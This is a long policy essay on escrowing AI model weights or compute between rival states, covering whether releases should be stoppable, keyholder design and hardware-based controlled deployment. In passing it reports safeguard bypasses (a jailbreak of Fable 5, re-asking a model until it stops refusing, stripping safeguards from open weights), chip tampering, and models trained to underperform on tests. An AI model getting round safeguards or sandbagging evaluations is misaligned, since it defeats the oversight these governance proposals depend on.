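# Irrevocable release of escrowed AI capabilities and emergency overrides for safety

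## What AI escrow is and why stopping a release is disputed

An AI escrow is an arrangement in which a state or company places an AI model, or the computing power to run one, outside its sole control until a stated condition is met. In an ordinary escrow, a house buyer gives the money to a lawyer, who pays the seller once the deed has changed hands, so neither side has to trust the other to go first. In an AI escrow, the *depositor* is the state or company that gives up the model or hardware, the *beneficiary* is the party the depositor has promised it to, and the *custodian* is whoever holds the deposit or runs the system that hands it over. The *release condition* that triggers the handover may be a date, an event or a test result.

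No escrow of this kind between states is publicly known. The AI literature on the idea consists of proposals, several of them only a few paragraphs long, in works on treaty verification, sharing AI's benefits or preventing war. They help work out what an escrow would need, but they are not evidence of how governments would behave under one.

### Weights, compute and keys

The part of an AI model worth putting in escrow is its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further for their own purposes.

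That makes a handover of weights final. Most research on this point concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also writes that they lose control at publication. The built-in safeguards do not last long either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a malicious user can retrain an open-weight model for harmful work, delete the code that blocks harmful uses, or undo the safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as international and irreversible. An escrow would give the weights to one state, which has its own reasons to guard them, so the risk of worldwide misuse is smaller than with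 publication. But the depositor still cannot get the weights back, and the recipient can still remove any restrictions that came with them.

A depositor can lend compute (specialised AI chips and the data centres that house them) and later withdraw it, but cannot do the same with weights. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and whoever physically holds it can switch it off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds most of its treaty designs around chips because states can put controls on a physical asset more easily than on data or algorithms.

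Encryption gives a little of the same control over weights until they are released. It scrambles the file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. The beneficiary could store the encrypted model on its own territory from the first day but could not use it until the key arrived, so the custodian's job is to guard the key. Cryptographers can also split a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five can rebuild it but two reveal nothing about it. A *keyholder* is a party whose share or signature counts towards releasing the model or stopping the release.

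### Why states might want an escrow

Some governments would accept limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of such systems and a possible international oversight body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more drastic plan, which would postpone the creation of AI far more capable than humans until adequate safety measures exist, potentially for decades.

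A state that holds back on AI development will want something in return. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list several reasons why a leading state might share AI benefits. For instance, it could make access to its AI conditional on joining common safety rules, or ease a race by reducing what states lose by coming second. Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, describes a trade in which the United States shares some of the gains from advanced AI and competitors stop certain high-risk development. He distinguishes ordinary benefits, such as money or monitored access to a model, from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. Handing over frontier weights is power-sharing, and he suspects that nothing less would persuade China to stop its most advanced work.

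The trade is vulnerable because one side holds back first and receives its benefit later, when the other side may no longer want to provide it. Justen describes the worry from China's side that the United States could break the agreement, keep the technology, and leave China with little to show for a burdensome commitment. He adds that the easier a benefit is to revoke, the more credibility it needs. Cash is hard to take back, but a provider can cut off a customer's online access to a model at any time.

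American allies already have AI access that can be revoked. Washington decides which NATO members may use the models most capable of cyberattack and defence, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Stanciuc (2026) described European impatience with this arrangement in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. G7 leaders have discussed giving "trusted partners" broader access, according to unnamed sources in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. These partners would still depend on others to keep trusting them, and Clare and colleagues count such dependence among the drawbacks of benefit sharing for states that want their own AI capabilities.

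The party that is ahead gains from every month of delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and warns that some actors may work to keep limits in place even after safe development has become possible. It also notes that how such limits should end has received little attention. When AI executives proposed slowing frontier development in 2026, President Trump refused because America had to stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Refusing to slow down is different from breaking a promise to share, but a government asked to wait three years for an American model would still weigh that refusal. Over the same weekend, Xi Jinping offered developing economies a China-led open-source AI network. Such offers reduce what a leading state can ask in return for a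 model it will deliver only years later.

Justen also argues that states' promises could become less reliable as AI improves. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with little consequence to itself, so its promises would be least reliable when it had to keep them. Escrow is one way to address this, because the depositor gives up control early, while it still needs the other side's cooperation.

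Escrow solves only part of the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which is mainly about a proposed tamper-proof module for AI chips, uses a simple model of two blocs that can each cooperate or race. Aarne and Petrie assume that good-faith cooperation keeps the balance of power roughly as it is and avoids the major risks, while an open race exposes both blocs to catastrophe. But either bloc can agree to cooperate and then race anyway. An escrow would assure the bloc that waits that it will receive what it was promised, but it would not detect secret training by that bloc or restrain the other from exploiting its lead in the meantime.

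Two existing proposals come close to holding a model for a beneficiary. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a US-led project that could securely transfer the weights of a jointly trained model to licensed bodies in each participating state. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, would encrypt the weights of a joint project's models and distribute the parts among its founding members. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine it names, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This is meant to keep the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Countries outside the project that stop frontier training would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and some trade rights, but not the weights. Neither plan sets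 a date on which a state that has held back receives a model outright, so anyone designing that kind of escrow has to adapt and combine mechanisms meant for other purposes.

### Escrow as a hostage

The most developed discussion of escrow in the AI literature has a different aim. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The concern is that a government that expects to be at America's mercy might start a preventive war. Under the paper's version of escrow, the United States would hand money, other assets or possibly compute to an independent third party, and would lose them if it broke its commitments. The deposit is collateral for the United States' own conduct, and no other party is waiting to receive it.

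Patell and Guest see three difficulties. One is deciding when to return the assets. If the United States recovers them on a fixed date, or once AI reaches some level, it can behave well until then and attack the day after. They therefore propose using chips, which the United States could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. It could house many of them in a jurisdiction it has little control over and run them remotely. If it reneged, the host could seize or destroy them. Failing that, the parties could delay the return until well after the United States reaches a given level of AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

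Choosing the size of the deposit is just as difficult, because a very large one is politically impossible and a small one deters nobody. Powerful AI makes the dilemma worse, since a sum that would hurt to lose today may be trivial in an economy that AI has transformed. Patell and Guest suggest, speculatively, raising the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips are poorly suited to this because they lose value as better ones appear, so the deposit would shrink in value unless the United States kept adding to it.

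A United States strong enough to overwhelm a rival might also be strong enough to take its deposit back by force. The custodian could threaten to destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same moment. That makes the attack harder, but the protection depends on how early the custodian detects it. Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative, think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to it today, and say it is far from obvious that it should.

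Harack and colleagues propose a similar device for verifying treaties. It is a neutral data centre, run by a third state or an international institution, which both the inspected and the inspecting state would check and monitor. Normally, nothing would enter or leave without the agreement of both. Its main purpose would be to test, without exposing secrets, whether a state's AI work complied with a treaty. States could also move ordinary AI work there, and a state that did so could no longer leave the treaty with all its compute intact. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties gradually increase, in step, the share of compute they keep on neutral ground, which would also help with the problem of ageing chips.

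The weak points are physical, since any host state can seize a building on its soil. Both parties might fear that a raid would expose their secrets, so each might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory without asking the other. Harack and colleagues concede that the security problems of such a site have no publicly known robust solution.

Model weights work poorly as a hostage because the depositor can keep a copy and so loses nothing if the custodian destroys the deposited file. They suit the other use of escrow, holding a promised benefit, but this raises similar difficulties. Instead of deciding when to return the assets, the parties must decide what should trigger the release. Instead of the size of the deposit, they must consider what the promised model will be worth after years of waiting. The likely thief is now the beneficiary, and one successful theft ends the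 arrangement for good. The biggest difference is who is harmed by destruction. Destroying a hostage punishes the party that misbehaved, whereas destroying or withholding a promised model deprives a party that may have kept every term of the bargain.

### The dilemma and an invented case

An *override* is any power to prevent, suspend or reverse a release from escrow after the release condition has come true. Whether an escrow should include one is disputed because each choice prevents one failure but allows another. If nobody can stop the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous, the beneficiary receives weights that nobody can recall, and everyone exposed to the danger bears the result. An override could stop that release, but the beneficiary, which has already done its part, would then depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the override, and the escrow was meant to make that goodwill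 unnecessary.

In a hypothetical case, Bloc A places the encrypted weights of its best model in escrow in January 2027, for release to Bloc B in January 2030. In return, Bloc B trains no frontier models of its own during those three years. Five keyholders take part in the release. The designers choose who the keyholders are and how many of them must agree to release the model or to stop the release.

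Bloc B gives up more than it may seem. If it began seven months behind, the gap Finke assumes between the United States and China, and could have kept up that pace, it would have matched the deposited model by itself in about August 2027. Instead, it waits another 29 months for the release, and by that date it has made its full sacrifice without yet receiving anything in return.

Bloc A has a different worry, which is that researchers may discover within three years that the model is dangerous. Suppose that in December 2029 Bloc A's testers report that the deposited model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The report may be true, but Bloc B has reason to doubt it because it arrives a month before Bloc A is due to lose an advantage. Bloc B's scientists cannot check the report unless the escrow includes a way to test the model without releasing it.

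## Deciding whether a release should be stoppable at all

In January 2027, before it signs anything, Bloc B can foresee the December 2029 report. It can see that Bloc A will one day have a motive to call the model dangerous, and that an override would let Bloc A act on that motive. An override therefore makes the promise worth less from the first day, even if nobody ever uses it. This is the main argument for a release that nobody can stop.

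### Why a revisable promise is worth less

Economists call the problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh at each moment than by keeping to a fixed rule, because people act on what they expect it to do later. Patents are one of their examples. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly to encourage research. Once the research is finished, the public would gain if anyone could copy the invention. Inventors who expect the government to break its promise do less research, so the public ends up with fewer inventions. The committee that awarded Kydland and Prescott the Nobel Prize (2004) considered this the paper's key insight and applied it to choices such as tax rates and monetary policy.

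The government in this example honestly wants what is best for its citizens at every stage, but what is best changes once the inventor has done the work. In an AI escrow, Bloc B's restraint corresponds to the inventor's work. By January 2030 Bloc A has had its three years without a competitor at the frontier, and it keeps that benefit even if it breaks its word. Only the release of the model remains, and Bloc A can only lose from it. An official who sincerely tries to weigh the danger at that point will be weighing it against a promise that no longer benefits Bloc A.

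Reputation is a partial remedy. If Bloc A wants another three years of restraint, or wants other states to trust its promises, it has a reason to deliver. Governments keep many agreements for this reason alone. But the remedy is weakest when a state has a commanding lead in AI, because it may expect to need fewer agreements in future. Justen has this worry about promises in general.

A stronger remedy is to give up the choice. Schelling wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a negotiator has visibly made it impossible to retreat, the other side stops waiting for him to do so. Schelling was thinking of opponents who want to extract concessions, whereas Bloc A is offering something in exchange for restraint, but the same logic applies, because Bloc A's promise is worth most to Bloc B when Bloc A cannot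 back out.

A binding commitment can have conditions. The agreement could provide for release on 1 January 2030 unless the model scores above a stated level on a stated test. That would bind Bloc A as firmly as a plain date, provided that Bloc A could not influence the test. Time inconsistency is an argument against discretion, meaning a decision that somebody makes when the day comes. But a safety override is most useful against dangers that nobody thought to write into a test, and responding to those requires discretion.

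### Two withdrawals of access in 2026

Two American decisions in 2026 show how quickly access to AI can end when one government is free to end it. They give foreign governments some idea of how heavily to discount a promise of access, although neither decision involved an escrow and Washington had not promised the affected users anything.

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no specifics about the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).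 A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days.

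The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order was a false stop, since blocking Fable 5 took nothing away from an attacker. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the government's public explanation was much less detailed. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That explanation would worry a rival state, because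 "US interests" covers much more than safety, and Bloc B could never show that a model it held was aligned with Bloc A's interests.

Access also came back with new conditions. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding requests. It offered the government expanded early access to new models, dedicated staff, and computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the order. But a party that can hold up a release can ask for something in exchange for letting it proceed. In an escrow, Bloc B would have to make these further concessions, even though it had already exercised restraint in exchange for the release.

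In November the United States restricted computing power as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, a small installation by current standards. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers long after the chips have arrived.

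The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents it as closing a loophole that lets Chinese companies remotely rent chips they may not import. For the US government, this enforces an existing policy, but a Chinese company that has built its work around a rented data centre abroad may see it differently. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

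Bloc B would need Bloc A's policy to hold for 36 months, but the November rule was at least the fourth major change of direction in 22 months. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) traces the earlier ones. In January 2025 the United States sorted every country into three tiers for chip exports. A new administration dropped that scheme in May 2025, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The article adds that countries in the middle tier had no international forum in which to contest their classification, and no right to an explanation or an appeal. Rules on the models themselves are even harder to predict. In October 2026 the administration had not yet published its framework for access to frontier models, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed whether the framework rules out sharing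 models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

A self-executing release would be immune to most of this. If a custodian outside American jurisdiction had held the weights of Fable 5 with instructions to hand them over on 15 June, the order of 12 June would not have stopped the handover. A beneficiary wants that guarantee, but the handover would also have gone ahead if the Amazon report had revealed a working method for attacking power grids.

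### The stop key as a target

Even a trustworthy override requires one or more keys, and other people may want to steal them or pressure whoever holds them. The best-known statement of this objection is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes proposals to build remote off-switches into AI chips and calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It argues that any built-in control creates a single point of failure, and that an attacker who takes control of it gains the same power as its rightful owner.

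The precedent NVIDIA cites is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted users' communications, but the government kept access through a key escrow system. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and according to NVIDIA, having a back door was enough to undermine users' confidence in the chip.

The company had a commercial reason to take this position, because a kill switch would have cost it sales in China, and in many other places if it were mandatory. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) dates the statement to August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator had summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that NVIDIA published the statement in both English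 and Chinese. American policymakers were considering requiring tracking features at the time.

The argument does not depend on NVIDIA's motives, though, and people with the opposite policy aims accept part of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof module on each AI chip so that governments can enforce rules. If someone tries to open the module, it erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. The design keeps this self-destruct mechanism entirely separate from the processor that receives outside instructions, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, someone with a single stolen credential might destroy a country's AI chips within hours.

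This objection is somewhat weaker for escrow. NVIDIA is mainly attacking controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, and Bloc B would have read the terms of an override before signing. A stolen stop key is also less dangerous than a stolen release key, because a thief could use it only to keep Bloc B from getting the model, not to get the model himself. A third state that fears Bloc B, or a faction in Bloc A that opposed the agreement, might still badly want to block the release. Bloc B, on the other hand, might bribe or threaten keyholders into doing nothing if it learned that they were about to use the override for good reason. Requiring several keyholders to agree makes theft and pressure harder, though it also affects how often the group decides wrongly.

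### Dangers that appear after approval

The first argument for an override is that testing before release can miss problems. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the government learned of the Amazon bypass within three days of release. Anthropic considers that bypass minor, but says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. It expected from the start that somebody would eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. In an escrow, a beneficiary that holds the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so the risk assessment has to cover everything the model can do without them.

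Tests of those underlying abilities also have problems. Petrie and colleagues expect it to be difficult to list all worrying capabilities in advance. They also say that designing tests that still work when a developer has trained a model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. This is one reason they want the rules on AI chips to be updatable in response to new risks, although they also discuss some workloads that the rules could allow irrevocably.

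The parties would learn a lot of relevant information during the three years in escrow. Bloc A would presumably keep using its own copy of the model, and its users and attackers would discover things that no tester had thought of. Outside researchers would build software tools around models of that generation, and such tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Without an override, the parties could not act on what they learned.

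The two possible mistakes also differ in how far anyone can repair them. Keyholders who wrongly stop a safe release can allow it a month later, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model once it is released. Delay narrows this difference, because a frontier model loses value as newer ones overtake it, and a long enough delay amounts to a refusal. Still, Bloc A can compensate Bloc B for a late model with money or a better model, while nobody could similarly compensate for a pandemic that a released model helped cause.

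Most of the people such a pandemic would kill live in countries that did not sign the agreement. Bloc A and Bloc B are entitled to risk their own security for a bargain they both want, but they cannot consent for everyone else. This seems to me the best reason for an override, and it holds even if both blocs would prefer not to have one. But outsiders also benefit from the restraint the escrow brings, and they lose it if the promise of release is so unreliable that Bloc B leaves the agreement and races. So they should not necessarily want as many stops as possible.

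Binding commitments can also create dangers. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, warns that the ability to make credible commitments can serve extortion as well as cooperation, and that a rigid commitment may turn out to be a mistake. The machinery that guarantees a promised release could also guarantee a threatened one, for instance if a state arranged to publish a dangerous model automatically unless its rivals paid. And if Bloc A discovered a real danger in December 2029 and the agreement had no override, it would have no lawful or peaceful way to stop the release, but it would probably still try. It might sabotage the custodian's systems, threaten the keyholders or, in the worst case, attack the building.

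### Weighing false stops against missed stops

A small model makes it possible to compare these arguments. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the escrowed model is dangerous.
- *B* is the benefit of releasing it.
- *D* is the harm that a dangerous model does if it gets out.
- *q* is the false-stop rate, the chance that keyholders block a safe model.
- *m* is the missed-stop rate, the chance that they let a dangerous one through.

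To keep the arithmetic simple, every stop is a permanent cancellation, and a dangerous model still brings the benefit *B* alongside the harm *D*.

The override helps when the model is dangerous and the keyholders stop it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *m*). Each time it avoids the harm but loses the benefit, for a net saving of *D* − *B*. It hurts when the model is safe and the keyholders stop it anyway, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q* and costs *B*. An override is therefore worth having if

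*p*(1 − *m*)(*D* − *B*) > (1 − *p*)*qB*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of danger is 5%, that keyholders miss one dangerous model in five, and that the harm would be 20 times the benefit. Nobody has measured any of these numbers. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 19*B*, or 0.76*B*, and the right side is 0.95*qB*. The override is worth having as long as *q* is below 0.80, meaning that keyholders wrongly block fewer than four safe models in five.

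The threshold is this lenient because the release has no net value on average without an override. The benefit is *B*, and the expected harm is 5% of 20*B*, which is also *B*. Even a very error-prone override can therefore destroy little value. Whenever the expected harm *pD* equals the benefit, the threshold for *q* is 1 − *m*.

Bloc B does a different calculation. Suppose that its three years of restraint cost it half of what the model is worth, or 0.5*B*, and that it ignores any harm to others. It receives the model if the model is safe and nobody stops it, or if the model is dangerous and the keyholders miss it. It will sign only if

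(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + *pm* ≥ 0.5.

With the same numbers, this holds only while *q* is no higher than about 0.48.

The two thresholds differ because only the first includes the harm *D*, which falls largely on people outside the agreement and is large enough to justify a great many mistakes. The second includes only what Bloc B gives up and receives. If *q* lies between 0.48 and 0.80, the override would do more good than harm in an agreement already in force, but Bloc B would never sign that agreement. The world would then also lose Bloc B's restraint, a loss the first formula leaves out, so the lower threshold is the one that matters for designers.

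The result depends heavily on *p* and *D*. The table below keeps *m* at 0.2 and shows, for three levels of harm, the highest false-stop rate at which an override is still worth having. The last column shows the highest false-stop rate at which Bloc B would sign, which does not depend on *D*.

| Chance of danger | *D* = 5*B* | *D* = 20*B* | *D* = 100*B* | Bloc B signs up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
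| 1% | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.80 | any | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.36 | any | any | 0.47 |

"Any" means the override would be worth having even if it blocked every safe model. In those cases the release has a negative expected value, and the parties should not have promised this model. In the top left corner, danger is unlikely and fairly mild, so a self-executing release is the better design. An override there does more harm than good unless keyholders almost never block a safe model.

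The table also shows how two reasonable parties can disagree. Suppose both blocs agree that the harm would be 20*B*. If Bloc A thinks the chance of danger is 10%, it will consider almost any override justified. If Bloc B thinks the chance is 1%, it will accept an override only if keyholders wrongly stop fewer than about one safe release in six. Neither can prove the other wrong, because the evidence for *p* would come from tests on a model that only Bloc A can examine freely.

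The highest false-stop rate Bloc B would accept depends on how much it loses by holding back. If it lost 0.8*B* instead of 0.5*B* from three years without frontier training, it would sign only up to a rate of about 0.17. The limit also depends on how much of the harm from a dangerous model Bloc B expects to suffer itself. If all of the harm fell on Bloc B, a release without an override would be worth nothing to it, and it would refuse to sign. It would sign with an override only if the false-stop rate were below about 0.27. So a stoppable release can be better for the beneficiary, and Bloc B should want one if it takes the danger seriously.

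Time inconsistency matters here because Bloc B needs to estimate the false-stop rate in January 2030, when its restraint is over. If Bloc A alone holds the override, Bloc B may assume that Bloc A will find a reason to use it and put *q* at 0.9. The escrow would then be worth about 0.1*B* to Bloc B, far less than it gives up through its restraint. Bloc A may sincerely intend to stop only dangerous models, but it cannot prove that in 2027. Past behaviour does not help much either. Even if Anthropic is right that the June order was a false stop, one case under a different legal power, with no treaty at stake, is not enough to establish a rate.

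Some of these quantities depend on how the override is designed. Keyholders who stop a release at the slightest suspicion will miss few dangerous models but block many safe ones, so *m* and *q* usually move in opposite directions unless the keyholders get better evidence. A false stop also does less harm if it only delays the release. If a delay reduced the model's value by a fifth, Bloc B would still expect to receive 0.77*B* even if every safe release were delayed, and it would sign.

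The harm *D* depends on what the beneficiary receives. Petrie and colleagues propose, as one use of their chip module, giving another state irrevocable private access to a model that it can run but cannot copy, modify or strip of its safeguards. If those restrictions reduced the harm from 20*B* to 5*B* without changing the benefit, the highest false-stop rate at which an override is worthwhile would fall from 0.80 to 0.17, and the case for an override would be much weaker.

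## Choosing what is released and what can still be stopped afterwards

Bloc A can keep its promise without handing over the model's weights. It could let Bloc B run the model on sealed chips, answer Bloc B's questions from its own servers, or supply computing power. With some of these options, somebody can still withdraw the capability after the release. An override before the release then matters less, because if nobody notices a danger in January 2030, the capability could still be withdrawn when the danger is discovered in March. But for as long as Bloc B uses the capability, it depends on whoever can withdraw it.

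The table lists five options, starting with the hardest to undo.

| What Bloc B receives | What it can do | Who can withdraw it | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | Run, copy, retrain and pass on the model | Nobody | Anything the model can do without safeguards, in the hands of anyone with a copy |
| Controlled deployment on its own chips | Run the model privately, with its safeguards | Nobody, if the rules on the chips are permanent | Misuse that the safeguards miss, and theft of the weights by tampering |
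| Chips with permanently allowed workloads | Run approved models for ever, and do other work while a licence lasts | The licence issuer, but only for the other work | Anything an approved model later proves capable of |
| Chips with expiring operating licences | Whatever the licence covers, which may include training | The licence issuer, at the next renewal | Harm before the licence runs out |
| Remote access to the depositor's servers | Send questions and receive answers | The depositor or its government, at once | Harm before the depositor notices misuse |

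The options can overlap. The same chip could need a licence for most work and have permanent permission to run one particular model.

### Plain weights

Most of the evidence on plain weights comes from models that anyone can download, and it suggests that built-in safeguards hardly slow people down. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, has thousands of versions from which users have removed the safeguards. Users have made hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 after postponing it for extra safety tests. Removing safeguards takes little skill or money. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, for instance by erasing dangerous knowledge from the weights, but critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around.

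Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without tampering with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of leading open-weight models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

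*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of what such models can do. Software developers often publish the fix for a security flaw before their users receive the update. GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, used published fixes to the Firefox browser to identify the flaws and build attacks that need only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

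Bloc B would probably not publish the escrowed weights, since it would gain more by keeping them to itself. But its intelligence services could remove the safeguards, retrain the model for cyberattacks and copy it to as many sites as they liked. Criminals or a third state could steal any of these copies, and Bloc A might never find out.

### Remote access

With remote access, Bloc A keeps the weights, and every question from Bloc B passes through Bloc A's servers. If a user finds a way around the safeguards, Bloc A can add a filter for everyone, ban that user or shut the model down. Anthropic relied on this control when it released Fable 5. It used monitoring to detect and shut down attacks that got past the model's safeguards, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to study how those attacks worked.

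Bloc B would find the same protections hard to accept. Its ministries' questions could stay in a rival's records for weeks, and Bloc A's government could cut off access as abruptly as Washington did with Fable 5. Khawam explains that the US Commerce Department treated foreigners' use of that hosted model as an export that required a licence, so it could intervene even though no weights had crossed a border. Moving the servers to a third country would reduce Bloc A's control, but the host country could then cut off access.

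### Private use that nobody can revoke

The proposal that comes closest to escaping the dilemma lets a state use a model without possessing it. In *flexHEG*, a talk on secure AI chips, Dalrymple (2025) suggested that rivals could agree to share powerful models by letting each party run them on its own hardware but not retrain them. The party that granted access could not revoke it, so it would have no leverage afterwards. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, call the general technique *controlled deployment*. It depends on their proposed tamper-proof chip module, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or *flexHEG*.

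Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a secret key and a second, simpler processor that controls everything going in or out. Bloc A would encrypt the weights so that only the keys in certain enclosures could unlock them, and Bloc B would install those enclosures in its own data centre. Bloc B's staff could then ask the model questions and read its answers. The second processor would keep the unencrypted weights inside the enclosure, block further training, and ensure that the model's safeguards were always running. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the key.

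Dalrymple also wants the module to work in a data centre where data can flow in but not out, so that it cannot send out information about its owner. Bloc B could then use the model for its hospitals, factories and research without Bloc A watching. Bloc A would know that Bloc B could not remove the safeguards, build a stronger model out of the weights or give copies to an ally. People outside both blocs would gain the most, because terrorists and criminals would have no unprotected copy to steal. Bloc B would benefit somewhat less than it would from plain weights, since it could not adapt the model to its own needs or study how Bloc A had built it.

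Whether the access is irrevocable depends on who can change the rules on the chips. Dalrymple wants new rules to reach the chips as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond quickly to an AI catastrophe. Governments could use the same channel to ban the escrowed model. He proposes allowing updates that permanently limit what later updates can do, so that governments could give up the power to impose that ban.

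Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would need a precise language for writing rules, and a definition in that language of everything the authorities have promised not to do. For an escrow, the definition would have to cover indirect bans, such as a rule that slows the model until it is useless. The engineers would then have to build the definition into a layer of software that nobody could ever correct. Even if all this worked, the authorities might not agree to be bound by it.

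A simpler method is to make updates optional. The chips would keep their original rules unless Bloc B chose to install new ones, which would make Bloc B's access permanent, along with any mistakes in the rules. If somebody discovered in 2031 that a phrase made the model ignore its safeguards, Bloc A could offer a patch, but Bloc B could refuse it. By contrast, Anthropic had to train only one new filter to protect every copy of Fable 5 in use.

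Private use also removes the monitoring that makes imperfect safeguards tolerable. Bloc B could spend years looking for a way around them, with as many attempts as it liked. For some purposes, it would not need to get around them. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot distinguish searching for software flaws to repair them from searching for flaws to exploit. Bloc B could also use the model's answers to train another model on ordinary chips, which is known as distillation. Dalrymple mentions limits on the amount and speed of use, which would slow this down.

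Tampering could turn controlled deployment into a release of plain weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how attackers could interfere with the manufacture of the chips, divert some to a secret data centre, or quietly open them in a known one. Training a forbidden model would require defeating the protections on a large number of chips, but stealing the escrowed model might require only the few that together hold one copy. Petrie and colleagues think nobody could justify complete trust in such protections until they have been in wide use, and they expect early versions to need occasional inspections. But Bloc B has little reason to let inspectors in once it has access that nobody can revoke.

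Bloc B would also have to worry that Bloc A had hidden an off-switch in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting each bloc design the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard to open. They do not recommend this for the processor inside, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Instead, everything could pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. That would catch many hidden flaws, but either bloc could then stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output.

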